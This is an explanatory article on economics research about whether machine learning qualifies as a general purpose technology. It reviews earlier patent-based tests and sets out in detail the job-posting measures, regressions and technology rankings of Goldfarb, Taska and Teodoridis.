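# Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis on machine learning as a general purpose technology

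## What a general purpose technology is, and how economists looked for one before 2020

A general purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that lets the industries using it innovate. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Economists care about the category because a few such technologies may have caused the long accelerations in economic growth. They abbreviate the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the name of OpenAI's models.

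Since about 2017, some economists have classed machine learning, the methods by which computers learn to predict from data, as a general purpose technology. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) asked whether anyone could judge this while the technology was still spreading, and tried to do so from the skills that employers listed in online job postings. Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis teach at business schools in Toronto and Los Angeles, and Bledi Taska worked at the company that collected the postings. They had a definition from the 1990s to work with, along with a few earlier, not very successful attempts to apply it to patents.

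### The idea, and the loop behind it

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general purpose technology in a 1995 article. They meant technologies that could be used in a wide range of sectors and that had "technological dynamism", a capacity to keep improving. Both had learned from their separate earlier research, on accounting and on CT scanners, how much of a technology's value comes from what its users invent around it.

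In 2010, Bresnahan turned this into three criteria: the technology is widely used, it is capable of ongoing technical improvement, and it enables innovation in application sectors, meaning industries that use a technology made elsewhere and may build their own innovations on it. In a later chapter on how inventors reuse old inventions, he called the third criterion "complementary innovation". This term is slightly more exact because it means that the user's invention and the underlying technology each make the other more valuable. The third criterion helps distinguish general purpose technologies from products such as paper clips, which are widely used but have not led any industry to reorganise around them.

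The criteria describe a feedback loop. A producing industry or a university laboratory shows that a technology is commercially viable, and firms in application sectors build products and processes on it. Their inventions spur further work on the core technology, and the improvements make another round of applications possible. Most inventions push out the production possibility frontier (the most an economy can make with the labour and capital it has) once, and then returns diminish. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, a general purpose technology pushes the frontier out several times.

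Electricity is the usual example of a general purpose technology. At first it lit streets and powered street railways. Engineers then improved power generation, while manufacturers developed washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators. Electricity also let factories change their layout, which mattered more than the energy they saved. A steam-powered factory had to line up its machines along a shaft driven by one engine. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could lay out the building to suit the work. These later innovations drove far more productivity growth than street lighting did.

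Electrification took decades in the United States. Edison's patent on the filament lamp dates from 1880. Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, collects figures from economic historians showing that electricity provided just over half of the mechanical drive capacity in American industry by 1920 and reached nearly 70% of households by 1929. Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, modeled sectors adopting a new technology one after another. Each adoption sets off a two-phase cycle, and sustained growth arrives only at the end of the sequence. In models of this kind, growth can stall or turn negative early on, while sectors are still putting the complementary pieces in place. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that the productivity slowdown in the United States was stronger in the information technology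 era than in the electrical era.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, explain how spillovers can also lead to too little investment. A washing-machine maker who raises the demand for electricity helps to make better generators worth building. This benefits the refrigerator maker, who doesn't pay for it. Since no sector collects the full return on its own inventions, each invests less than would be best for the economy as a whole, and the feedback loop between them is slower than it could be.

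The lag makes it hard to judge a young technology by its productivity figures. The theory predicts weak figures for a general purpose technology in its first decades, but an unsuccessful technology would produce weak figures too.

Economists also disagree about whether the theory fits electricity, its standard example. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. It reports no general boost to productivity, with gains that varied widely between countries. This is evidence against treating the label "general purpose technology" as a forecast of growth. It does not refute the loop, which depends on what users invent and so may run faster in one country than in another.

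### What a firm would do with an early answer

Goldfarb and colleagues wrote for managers as well as economists. They argue for judging early whether a technology is general purpose, because by the time the answer is clear in hindsight, other firms have captured most of the value.

When a technology needs invention in many sectors, a firm benefits from working with academics, suppliers and even competitors, because no single firm can produce all the pieces. If the technology turns out to be an ordinary one, that collaboration is wasted effort, and the firm may also have given away its advantage to a rival.

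Whether a technology is general purpose also affects who profits from it. When an invention applies across many industries, its inventor struggles to keep most of the value, and the profits tend to go to owners of complementary assets, the other things a business needs before the invention is useful to it. A firm that expects a general purpose technology might therefore invest in those assets and the matching skills, and leave the core inventing to others. Complementary assets matter less for a narrower technology.

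A firm also needs patience, because returns that depend on other people's inventions arrive late. It needs budgets that it does not judge by the standards of daily operations, and managers who will tolerate experiments and changes to how the business runs. It would be foolish to do all this for every fashionable technology. By 2022 researchers had claimed general purpose status for machine learning, cloud computing, blockchain, nanotechnology, 3D printing and the internet of things, and these claims are unlikely to all be right.

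### Five attempts with patents

Historians and economists first tried to identify general purpose technologies by picking a technology, tracing its spread and arguing that it qualified. This method works for steam, but not for a technology that has yet to spread. From 2004, researchers turned to patents, which are plentiful, dated and sorted by the patent office into several hundred technological classes. Patents also cite earlier patents, so the number of later patents that cite a given one (its "forward citations") is a rough measure of its influence.

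Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas went first, in 2004, with a study of electricity. They examined how patents granted between 1976 and 2002 cited 1920s patents held by publicly traded American companies. They counted a patent as more general when the patents citing it covered more varied technologies. Although electrical patenting grew faster than any other category in the 1920s, they rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general purpose technology.

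If a patent-based test rejects electricity, the textbook general purpose technology, then either electricity was misclassified or the test does not measure what it should. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) argues that the test is at fault because patent statistics are the wrong instrument for productivity effects. Using cointegration analysis, a statistical technique for finding out whether two series move together over the long run, it finds that electrification had a clear effect on energy productivity in the broad branches of Swedish industry that put electricity to multiple uses. Petralia also faults the measure. Inferring a 1920s invention's influence from citations made half a century later requires two assumptions that look doubtful, that citations capture the knowledge in a patent and that the citation pattern holds over decades.

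Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, searched without a candidate in mind. Starting from about three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999, they kept the 780 most cited, each with more than three times the citations of a patent at the 99th percentile. Their central measure was generality. For a given patent, let *s*ⱼ be the share of its citations that come from class *j*. Then

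generality = 1 − Σ *s*ⱼ²

A patent whose citations all come from one class scores 0 on generality. One with ten citations, split evenly between two classes, scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and one with ten citations from ten different classes scores 0.9. A patent with few citations can't be cited from many classes, so its raw score tends to be low. Hall and Trajtenberg corrected for this by multiplying the score by *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of citations. They computed generality under five different ways of classifying patents. They also measured how general the citing patents were, how fast patenting grew in the classes of the cited and citing patents, and how long citations took to arrive.

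The measures pointed to different technologies. Generality favoured chemicals, partly because the American system splits chemistry into many neighbouring classes, so a citation from a closely related class counts as much as one from a distant field. The growth measure favoured computing. Long citation lags mostly picked out old, slow-moving fields such as packaging, although Hall and Trajtenberg had expected them in a technology that takes decades to spread. They wrote that it was "not obvious how to combine these measures", and settled for patents in the top fifth on all three of generality, the generality of their citing patents and class growth. Twenty patents qualified, and eighteen of them concerned information and communication technology, including seven on object-oriented and windows-based software and four on internet commerce and communication.

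That is quite a persuasive picture of the 1980s and 1990s, and Hall and Trajtenberg called it a "qualified success". But they chose the combination of measures after seeing that the separate ones conflicted, and they already had a fair idea of what the answer should look like. They also warned that semiconductor firms had begun to accumulate patents for use in lawsuits and licensing deals, which would inflate the growth figures for reasons unrelated to any technology's reach.

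Feldman and Yoon (2012), in *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, studied a single invention, the method for recombining DNA that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer patented. They tested whether the Cohen–Boyer patents stood out from a control group in technological complementarity, applicability and discontinuity, and concluded that the technique had the characteristics of a general purpose technology. Using a control group was a real improvement because it let them check whether the patents were more general than comparable ones, which doesn't require an agreed threshold for "general".

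Stuart Graham and Maurizio Iacopetta applied citation measures to nanotechnology in work published in 2014. They used the generality score alongside the Gini coefficient, which measures unevenness on a scale from 0 (spread equally) to 1 (all in one place). They reported that nanotechnology patents were more general than information technology patents. But few people would say that nanotechnology had by then changed more industries than the computer, so the result suggests that varied citations do not always indicate wide economic reach.

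Petralia (2020), in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, dropped forward citations and built one indicator for each part of the definition. Petralia measures scope for improvement by the growth rate of patenting. For breadth of use, Petralia uses text mining to search all patents for vocabulary specific to the technology, then counts the classes in which those words appear. For complementarity with other technologies, Petralia counts the other classes that appear alongside the technology's own on the same patents.

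The 2017 draft shows why the second step helps. In 1960 the Ampex company received a patent on a magnetic tape recorder. The patent's main class belongs to computers and communications, and it cites only patents in that category and in mechanics, although its text is full of electrical terms. Citations mark the limits of what an inventor may claim, so an inventor who merely uses electrical parts has no need to cite patents for them. Across the whole patent record, the word search found electrical vocabulary in under 5% of non-electrical classes in 1850 and in more than 80% by the end of the 1930s. Electrical patents rose from about 1% of all American patents in 1850 to almost 10% in 1930, and by the early 1920s electrical technology combined with a wider range of outside classes than any other broad category did.

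Electricity therefore passed the test for a general purpose technology. In the published article, Petralia added computers and communications as a second test case and found that sectors that adopted more of such a technology, as measured by patents, also grew more. An accompanying dataset, *GPT Indicators* (2020), gives the yearly figures for every American patent class since 1920.

One of the three objections Goldfarb and colleagues raise to the patent tests is delay. Four of the five studies rely on forward citations, which Goldfarb and colleagues say mean little until about a decade has passed. The exact figure is a matter of judgement, since Hall and Trajtenberg's own curve shows over half of a patent's citations arriving within six years of its application. Either way, a manager cannot wait that long. Petralia's method avoids the wait for citations, but a patent still takes around three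 years from application to grant.

Nobody has fixed the second fault using patent data, because a patent records only that someone invented something, and adoption is half of the definition of a general purpose technology. A hospital that buys software and trains its staff to use it has adopted a technology, but this doesn't produce a patent.

The last objection is that many newer technologies, unlike electricity, have no patent classes of their own. The US patent office treats artificial intelligence as a collection of patents scattered over many classes, so a researcher has to decide which patents count as AI before measuring anything.

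All three tests share a deeper problem. In a 2019 review of citation measures, Adam Jaffe and Gaétan de Rassenfosse pointed out that economists have no independent measure of how general-purpose a technology is, only "broad conceptions". Researchers have therefore judged each test by whether it gives the expected result for electricity or computing. When Moser and Nicholas got an unexpected result, their critics looked for a fault in the method, and may well have been right to. But if researchers trust a test only when it confirms what they already believe, it can do little to settle a disputed case, and machine learning was about to become one.

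### How machine learning got the label

In September 2017 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research network, held its first conference on the economics of AI, in Toronto. The organisers, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, asked economists to imagine that the leading members of the profession had met in 1995, just before the internet began to transform industries, and had planned their research in advance. About thirty economists were to do the same for AI and plan a twenty-year research agenda. The conference programme, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), also lists a dinner panel with Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, three prominent AI researchers.

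The proceedings appeared in 2019 as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, and the first of its four parts is titled "AI as a GPT". The conference's purpose affects how far that part's six chapters can be relied on as evidence. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say in their *Introduction* that they wanted participants to discuss work still to be done rather than present standard research papers, and that participants were free to engage in "informed speculation".

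Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson opened the volume by asking why measured productivity growth had fallen by half over the previous decade while AI systems were matching people at more and more tasks. Their NBER abstract gives four possible explanations: the hopes were false, the statistics missed the gains, a few firms captured the gains at others' expense, or the gains had yet to come. They thought the last most likely, because machine learning had not spread widely and, like earlier general purpose technologies, would need new skills, new processes and reorganised firms before it had its full effect. They noted that in the previous wave of computerisation, firms' intangible assets had come to about ten times their direct investment in hardware.

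They argued that machine learning was a general purpose technology because it seemed likely to matter in many sectors, they expected it to keep improving, and complementary innovations had already appeared. Goldfarb and colleagues later complained that such claims generally rest on widespread use and disregard the other criteria. That seems unfair to this chapter, which addressed all three. The chapter's weakness was that its evidence consisted of examples and historical parallels. It had no measure on which machine learning might have scored badly, and it did not compare machine learning with any rival technology.

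Cockburn, Henderson and Stern came closer to measurement. They divided AI into robotics, symbolic systems (programs that manipulate explicit rules and symbols) and learning, in particular deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They argued that only learning was likely to be a general purpose technology, and that it might also be "the invention of a method of inventing". Zvi Griliches had used that phrase in 1957 to describe hybrid corn, which gave breeders a way to make many new varieties, each suited to its own locality. Deep learning might likewise change how research is done wherever it depends on classification and prediction. Their opening example was Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules might make drugs, though no drug found this way had yet reached the market.

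Cockburn and colleagues analysed a database of scientific papers and patents in the three fields from 1990 to 2015, an exercise they called preliminary. They found a marked shift in learning research towards applications, particularly after 2009, led at first by researchers outside the United States. The data help show whether scientists in other fields had taken up the method, which is part of the third criterion, but are much less informative about firms. In a published comment, Matthew Mitchell suggested that AI might prove to be a very efficient method of imitation rather than a technology for innovation. Paper counts cannot settle which it is, and the two would require opposite policies on intellectual property.

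Trajtenberg, who had helped to coin the term, closed this part of the book with *Artificial Intelligence as the Next GPT*. By then AI's status as a general purpose technology was assumed, and Trajtenberg did not test it. The chapter is about what would follow if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Starting from Joel Mokyr's work on economic history, Trajtenberg argued that new technologies create winners and losers, and that this split may threaten democracy where it coincides with the existing political divide. Trajtenberg therefore wanted governments to experiment early with education, the professional standing of service jobs and the direction of technical change.

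Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, ran a more direct test. In *Deep Learning, Deep Change?*, first circulated in 2018, they identified the deep learning papers in a large archive of scientific preprints and checked them against the definition of a general purpose technology. They concluded that deep learning qualified because the number of papers had grown rapidly and the method had spread into new fields and had an impact there. The paper was on the programme of the NBER's 2019 *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* conference, with Bresnahan as discussant. Preprints appear within months, so the test avoided the long wait for citations. But preprints come from researchers, so neither the archive nor patent records would have shown that a bank or hospital had started hiring people to use machine learning.

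## How the job-posting test was built and checked against patents, 2021 to 2023

A bank or hospital that adopts a new technology usually has to hire people who understand it, and it advertises those jobs publicly. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis built their test on these job postings. The Mack Institute at Wharton posted a draft of their paper in March 2021 that covered 22 technologies. A revised version covering 21 came out in February 2022 as NBER Working Paper 29767. The peer-reviewed journal *Research Policy* published the final article in the first issue of its 2023 volume.

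The 2021 draft and the 2022 working paper have the same title but different emphases. The draft is mainly about machine learning, and the comparison with patents comes near the end. The working paper proposes a general method, checks it against patents, and then applies it to machine learning. It also drops one technology, virtual machines (software that lets one computer behave like several). The draft had already left virtual machines out of its rankings because 45% of the 2019 postings that mentioned them also mentioned cloud computing.

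The paper belongs to the NBER's working paper series, which circulates research for comment before any peer review. Goldfarb is an NBER affiliate who co-organises its conferences on the economics of AI and co-edits the resulting books, but this was not a conference paper. It does not appear in the NBER programmes for 2018, 2019 and 2020, or in that of the NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2021).

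Other people at those conferences were already working with job advertisements. The 2019 NBER programme includes a paper by Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe that used postings to study technological change in white-collar work, and the 2020 programme includes one by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on AI and jobs.

### Why postings show a technology early, and later stop showing it

Firms need skilled people both to develop a technology and to adopt it, so their job postings should reveal their plans before their patents do. Postings are public the day they appear, with no wait for a patent office. Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt had shown in 2012 that data on labour demand could track the spread of a new technology. Postings also identify the employer's industry and the skills it wants, which indicate fairly well whether the job involves research.

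A technology that succeeds completely will fade from job postings, much as one that fails does. Goldfarb and colleagues give the example of the internet in their 2021 draft. In its early days employers asked for internet skills, but today they assume that an applicant can use email and don't mention it. Postings that mentioned Web 2.0, a label for interactive websites, fell from 20,246 in 2010 to 3,627 in 2019. We can't tell from the count whether firms had given up on these tools or had come to take them for granted.

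The test therefore works only during a certain period in a technology's life. It would miss electricity, which employers no longer list as a skill, and it may underrate quantum computing, which few firms can yet use.

Postings also record what an employer wants, which may differ from what it gets or does. Some postings lead to no hire, and some employers may list a fashionable skill mainly to signal their intentions. One of the machine learning postings that Goldfarb and colleagues print is for a product manager at the software company Salesforce. It lists 25 skills, including machine learning, "quick learner" and product sales.

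### The postings and the technologies

The data come from Burning Glass Technologies, Taska's employer, which gathered advertisements from more than 40,000 online job boards, removed duplicates and converted the text into a form computers could analyse. Goldfarb and colleagues used 202,049,236 American postings from January 2010 to October 2019, which Burning Glass describes as nearly every job posted online in that period. In 2018, Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found the dataset broadly representative of the American job market, though skewed towards jobs that need more skill.

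Burning Glass tags each posting with skills from a list of 17,422, which it groups into 644 clusters. A posting counts towards machine learning if it has at least one skill from the "machine learning" cluster, and it can count towards several technologies.

Goldfarb and colleagues chose the technologies from the "hype cycle" lists of Gartner, a consultancy that has published a yearly chart of emerging technologies since 1995. They kept every technology on the lists up to 2019 that was also a Burning Glass skill. This left 21, including machine learning, robotics, blockchain, polymer science and the gene-editing method CRISPR. They excluded mobile phones, tablets and drones because they were too broad to match to a skill, and "smart workplaces" because it was too vague.

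Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis used Gartner's lists so that they would not be choosing the technologies to compare with machine learning themselves. This mattered because one of them had co-edited a book with a section called "AI as a GPT". They also tried the technologies that had appeared on the covers of *Science* or *Nature* between 2000 and 2015, which produced a shorter version of the same list with fracking added.

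They then separated research jobs from the rest, counting a posting as research if it listed at least one skill from any of four clusters: research methodology, laboratory research, medical research and clinical research. This gave 4,269,779 research postings, about 2% of the total. One of them, for an oncology data scientist at AstraZeneca, listed both machine learning and clinical research.

Goldfarb and colleagues preferred skills to job titles because titles can be misleading. A market researcher, for example, does not do research in the scholarly sense. The skill clusters do not entirely solve this problem. The paper's example of a research posting for virtual reality is a vice-president's job at Synchrony Financial, a consumer finance company, and the skills include market research, consumer research and focus groups.

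The authors expect the clusters to miss some research jobs, but argue that this won't distort the comparison as long as it affects all technologies similarly. That condition is doubtful because three of the four clusters describe laboratory or medical work, so they are more likely to include a biologist using CRISPR than an engineer improving a cloud computing system.

### Four measures for three criteria

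Goldfarb and colleagues tested each of Bresnahan's three criteria using something they could count in job postings. They used one measure for wide use, two for ongoing improvement and one for innovation in application sectors.

| Measure | Criterion | Reading that favours a general purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of all the technology's postings across industries | Widely used | Low |
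| Number of research job postings | Capable of ongoing technical improvement | High |
| Research job postings as a share of the technology's postings | Capable of ongoing technical improvement | High |
| Gini coefficient of research job postings across industries | Enables innovation in application sectors | Low |

The measure for application sectors is based on the idea that if drug companies, banks and car makers all advertise for researchers who know machine learning, they are probably trying to invent things with it.

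The measures of ongoing improvement are less direct, because a researcher may use machine learning without improving it, just as many scientists use microscopes without improving them. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore treat research hiring as only a necessary condition, since a technology that hardly any researchers work with is unlikely to keep improving.

The Gini coefficient is best known as a measure of income inequality. For *n* industries, where *x*ᵢ is the number of postings in industry *i* and *x̄* is the average,

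G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

The numerator adds up the gaps between every pair of industries, counting each pair twice. If a technology has ten postings divided 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 among five industries of equal size, the gaps add up to 14, or 28 when counted twice. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 2 = 100, so the Gini coefficient is 0.28. If the ten postings are instead divided 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9, the gaps add up to 38, and the coefficient is 0.76. The paper's calculation uses three-digit industry codes from the North American Industry Classification System. Broader two-digit codes gave the same findings.

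Hall and Trajtenberg's generality score, by contrast, uses the sum of squared shares, which ignores industries with no postings. Adding five such industries to the first example leaves the sum of squares at 0.26 but raises the Gini coefficient from 0.28 to 0.64. The Gini coefficient is the better choice for measuring how widely a technology has spread because it takes into account the industries that don't use it.

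A low Gini coefficient is partly a sign that a technology has many postings, because a small number of postings cannot cover many industries. Employers posted only 20 research jobs for 3D printing in 2010. Those jobs could have reached at most 20 of the roughly 100 industries at this level of the classification, so the coefficient could not have fallen below about 0.8 however evenly the jobs were spread. Hall and Trajtenberg adjusted their score for a similar problem, but Goldfarb and colleagues do not mention an adjustment.

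No theory specifies how to weigh the four measures against each other. Goldfarb and colleagues rank the technologies on each one and look for those near the top of all four.

### The patent benchmark

To check whether their job-posting measures were valid, Goldfarb and colleagues compared them with an adapted version of Petralia's patent test. Most of the technologies have no patent class of their own, so the researchers searched Google Patents for the keywords that define each technology in the Burning Glass data and looked up the classes of the patents they found. They left out polymer science because its only keyword was too generic. The comparison covered 20 technologies and patents granted from 2010 to 2019.

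The adaptation lost some of Petralia's detail. With keywords alone, Goldfarb and colleagues could not measure breadth of use and complementarity separately. Their two outcomes were the number of patents granted each year, a proxy for scope for improvement, and the number of three-digit patent classes those patents fall in, a proxy for breadth. Because their period was short, they also used a yearly count where Petralia had used a growth rate, but a count mostly reflects how big a technology already is.

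The number of classes a group of patents covers also depends on the group's size. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) compares four ways of deciding which American patents count as AI. The largest group, chosen by the patent office's own machine learning model, covered 78% of the detailed patent classes in 2019, while a much smaller group chosen by keyword covered 67%. But the average patent in the largest group belonged to fewer classes than the average patent in any other group, so the largest group covered more classes at least partly because it contained so many patents.

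In the same comparison, the keyword patents averaged 0.76 on the generality index, compared with 0.68 for the patent office's group, and also grew fastest. *Measuring artificial intelligence* concludes that someone who wanted AI to look like a strong general purpose technology could get that result by choosing keywords. This matters less for Goldfarb and colleagues, who used keywords for all 20 technologies. But they used the same vocabulary to find the postings and the patents, so a popular term could raise both counts and make them seem to agree.

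Goldfarb and colleagues tested the agreement between postings and patents with Poisson regressions, which suit count outcomes. Each regression relates one posting measure to one patent outcome. Year effects remove changes common to all technologies in a given year, so the results compare technologies with one another. For the forecasts, the researchers related patents from 2015 through 2019 to postings from five years earlier, controlling for the patent outcome at that earlier date.

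| Posting measure | Patents, same year | Patent classes, same year | Patents, five years later | Patent classes, five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, all postings | −3.672 | −1.485 | −1.360 | −0.044 (not significant) |
| Research job postings, in hundreds | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.010 | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Research share of postings | −5.364 | −0.979 | −1.838 | −0.097 (not significant) |
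| Gini coefficient, research job postings | −3.346 | −1.675 | −2.518 | −0.238 |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so −3.672 means that a technology with a Gini coefficient 0.1 lower than another's in the same year has about 44% more patents. It also has about 16% more patent classes. Both differences are sizeable and in the expected direction. The results for the number of research job postings and their Gini coefficient are also in the expected direction.

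A technology whose research share is ten percentage points higher has about 42% fewer patents. The 2021 draft's explanation is that, except for machine learning, technologies with very high research shares tend to do badly on the other measures. CRISPR and nanotechnology, for instance, have many research jobs but few jobs overall.

The patent results contradict the job-posting test on the share of research jobs. Goldfarb and colleagues say this is the one measure for which they had no expectation about the sign. But their ranking counts a high research share in a technology's favour, and they had argued that a technology capable of improvement should have a disproportionate share of research jobs.

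### How much the postings predict

Job postings were used to get an earlier answer than patents could give, so whether they forecast patents matters more than whether the two agree in the same year. In the 2022 working paper, Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that their measures predict the patent-based measures at least five years ahead, beyond what past patents predict. For the number of patents, all four coefficients are statistically significant, though the research share again has a negative sign. For the number of patent classes, only the Gini coefficient of research job postings is significant, and its effect is small. A Gini coefficient 0.1 lower is associated with about 2% more classes.

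This is a serious gap, because the number of classes is the benchmark's only measure of breadth, and breadth is what makes a technology general. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis say that the prediction is weaker here. When they tried other intervals, the result for research job postings was somewhat stronger at four years and disappeared at six.

The patent-count forecasts have a different problem, because the regression controls for past patents as a plain number, in thousands, while the outcome is on a logarithmic scale. With the published coefficient of 0.090, a technology that had 500 patents five years earlier gets a forecast only about 5% higher than one that had 10, though the actual gap would probably remain far larger. The posting measures can then appear to predict the rest of the difference, even though the old patent counts already contained that information. The control works better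 in forecasts of the number of classes, which varies over a much narrower range. That may be why the posting measures add so little to those forecasts.

The reported significance levels also overstate the strength of the evidence. A standard error indicates how far chance alone might move a coefficient, and researchers "cluster" standard errors when some observations are related to each other. Goldfarb and colleagues clustered by year, which gives the five-year forecasts only five clusters. The method needs many more to be reliable, and with five it tends to make results look more certain than they are. Clustering by year also ignores the most obvious relationship in the data, which is between observations of the same technology in different years. Robotics in 2016 was much like robotics in 2015, so 100 observations of 20 technologies contain far less information than 100 unrelated ones.

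In the 2021 draft, Goldfarb and colleagues clustered standard errors by technology, which allows for correlation between observations of the same technology. The draft covered 16 technologies, used a somewhat different specification from the later version and included a third outcome, the growth rate of patenting. They described the overall result as weak prediction. The Gini coefficient of all postings strongly predicted patents, patent growth and patent classes five years later, while the number of research job postings predicted only the number of classes. Neither the research share nor the Gini coefficient of research job postings significantly predicted any of the three outcomes.

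Two measures forecast patent classes in the 2021 version and a different one did in the 2022 version, so none did in both. The most consistent result across the two versions is that technologies in demand across many industries later received more patents. This is useful support for the measure of wide use, but much weaker support for the research measures, on which the case for machine learning depends most.

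In the draft, prediction was strongest for technologies with fewer than 20 patents in 2010, the ones a manager would most want to know about early. But only some of the 16 technologies had so few patents, and the comparison does not appear in the 2022 working paper.

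## What the postings showed about machine learning between 2010 and 2019

American employers posted 7,255 jobs listing machine learning skills in 2010. In 2019 they posted 152,002, about 21 times as many, although the data for that year run only through the end of October. The jobs also became more evenly spread across industries, with their Gini coefficient falling from 0.78 to 0.65. Research job postings grew almost as fast, from 989 to 19,772, and their Gini coefficient fell further, from 0.86 to 0.60.

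The research share of machine learning postings hardly changed, going from 13.6% to 13.0%. In robotics it fell from 10.8% to 6.1%, as we might expect when ordinary firms take up a technology. Goldfarb and colleagues infer from the steady machine learning share that research is a key part of how employers apply machine learning.

The paper's appendix counts machine learning research postings by industry. In 2010, 44% of those with a recorded industry came from the information sector or from professional and technical services, which together contain most software and IT consulting firms. By 2019, these two sectors' share had fallen to 31%. Over the same period, research postings rose from 58 to 930 in retail, from 49 to 1,006 in health care and from 117 to 2,682 in finance and insurance. This is roughly the hiring pattern to expect if application sectors were starting to invent things with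 machine learning.

The counts by industry are rough, though. About 28% of the machine learning postings in 2019 have no industry listed, presumably because many advertisements leave out the employer's name. Postings in administrative and support services rose from 165 to 14,250, but that sector includes staffing agencies, so some of those jobs were probably with clients in other industries.

### How machine learning ranked

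Goldfarb and colleagues ranked 16 technologies on each of their four measures, with 1 as the most favourable rank. They set aside five others that overlap heavily with machine learning. These are the 2019 ranks of the four strongest candidates:

| Technology | Wide use | Number of research postings | Research share | Spread of research postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
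| Robotics | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Cloud computing | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Telecommunications | 1 | 4 | 14 | 5 |

Only machine learning does well on all four measures. CRISPR, nanotechnology and polymer science have higher research shares than machine learning, but they rank 15th, 14th and 13th on wide use. Service-oriented architecture, a way of building software out of separate services, ranks fourth on wide use, one place above machine learning, so it would look like the better candidate on that measure alone. It ranks 12th or lower on the other three.

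Goldfarb and colleagues conclude from these ranks that machine learning is "relatively likely" to be a general purpose technology. They don't say definitively that it is one, because their data provide no threshold above which a technology qualifies. They can rank technologies but can't tell how many are general purpose, and a list of 16 technologies would have one at the top even if none of them were.

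Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis had no formula for weighting the measures, and they gave particular importance to the spread of research postings, which represents innovation in application sectors. This choice favors machine learning, which ranks first on that measure, but the result doesn't depend on it. A plain average of the four ranks gives machine learning 2.75, robotics 3.75, cloud computing 5 and telecommunications 6. If the other three measures were weighted equally, robotics would overtake machine learning only if wide use had more than about 44% of the total weight. I think the lack of a threshold is a much bigger problem than the lack of a weighting formula.

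Technologies with many research postings tend to have them spread over many industries, partly because a handful of postings cannot cover many industries. Machine learning's first place on both measures is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Across all 16 technologies, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.90, and machine learning, cloud computing and robotics come first, second and third on both. CRISPR is the main exception, coming fifth for the number of research postings but 11th for their spread.

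Goldfarb and colleagues argue that managers can use the ranking even without a threshold. Some management scholars place technologies on a continuum by how much innovation they enable in other fields, with general purpose technologies at the far end and "junior GPTs" short of it. Much of the advice for technologies at the far end, such as collaborating with other organisations and waiting longer for returns, also applies to junior GPTs on a smaller scale. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it leaves open the harder question in the paper's title, whether machine learning could be a general purpose technology.

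### The technologies that ranked lower

Goldfarb and colleagues are more confident about what does not qualify. Radio-frequency identification (the tags that track goods), Web 2.0 and service-oriented architecture all did badly. Hardly anyone had called these general purpose, so the authors treat the result as a sign that their method can tell technologies apart, although these were easy cases.

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis also think it unlikely that blockchain, 3D printing, nanotechnology or the internet of things is a general purpose technology in its current form, although researchers had claimed that all four were. Blockchain went from no postings in 2010 to 15,829 in 2019, but it ranks ninth or 11th on every measure. 3D printing ranks between fifth and eighth. Nanotechnology had slightly fewer postings in 2019 (1,081) than in 2010 (1,143), and it ranks 13th for the spread of its research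 jobs. By contrast, the earlier citation study found nanotechnology patents more general than information technology patents.

The case against the internet of things as a general purpose technology is weaker. Its postings grew about fortyfold, and it ranks fourth for the spread of research postings, ahead of telecommunications. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis list it among the five technologies that look relatively likely to qualify on that criterion.

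Quantum computing ranks last for wide use and 15th for the spread of research, but Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis consider it too undeveloped to judge and say it may someday qualify as a general purpose technology.

### Six technologies that employers ask for together

The five technologies missing from the ranking are data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence (software that turns company records into reports) and natural language processing (software that handles human language). Goldfarb and colleagues grouped them with machine learning because employers often want them in the same job. In 2019, 54% of postings that listed natural language processing also listed machine learning, as did 36% of those that listed data science. Of the postings that listed machine learning, 45% also listed data science.

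The overlap could mean that employers have several names for one technology, that a newer technology is gradually replacing an older one, or that the technologies work best in combination. Postings alone cannot settle which, and the authors conclude only that nobody should assess the six separately. They do report the measures for each one, however, and the 2019 figures are awkward for a paper about machine learning:

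| Technology | Gini coefficient, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini coefficient, research postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 0.56 | 26,527 | 14.1% | 0.55 |
| Data mining | 0.49 | 13,499 | 14.3% | 0.51 |
| Business intelligence | 0.42 | 10,921 | 3.2% | 0.56 |
| Machine learning | 0.65 | 19,772 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
| Big data | 0.63 | 12,540 | 4.8% | 0.64 |
| Natural language processing | 0.67 | 4,250 | 10.8% | 0.73 |

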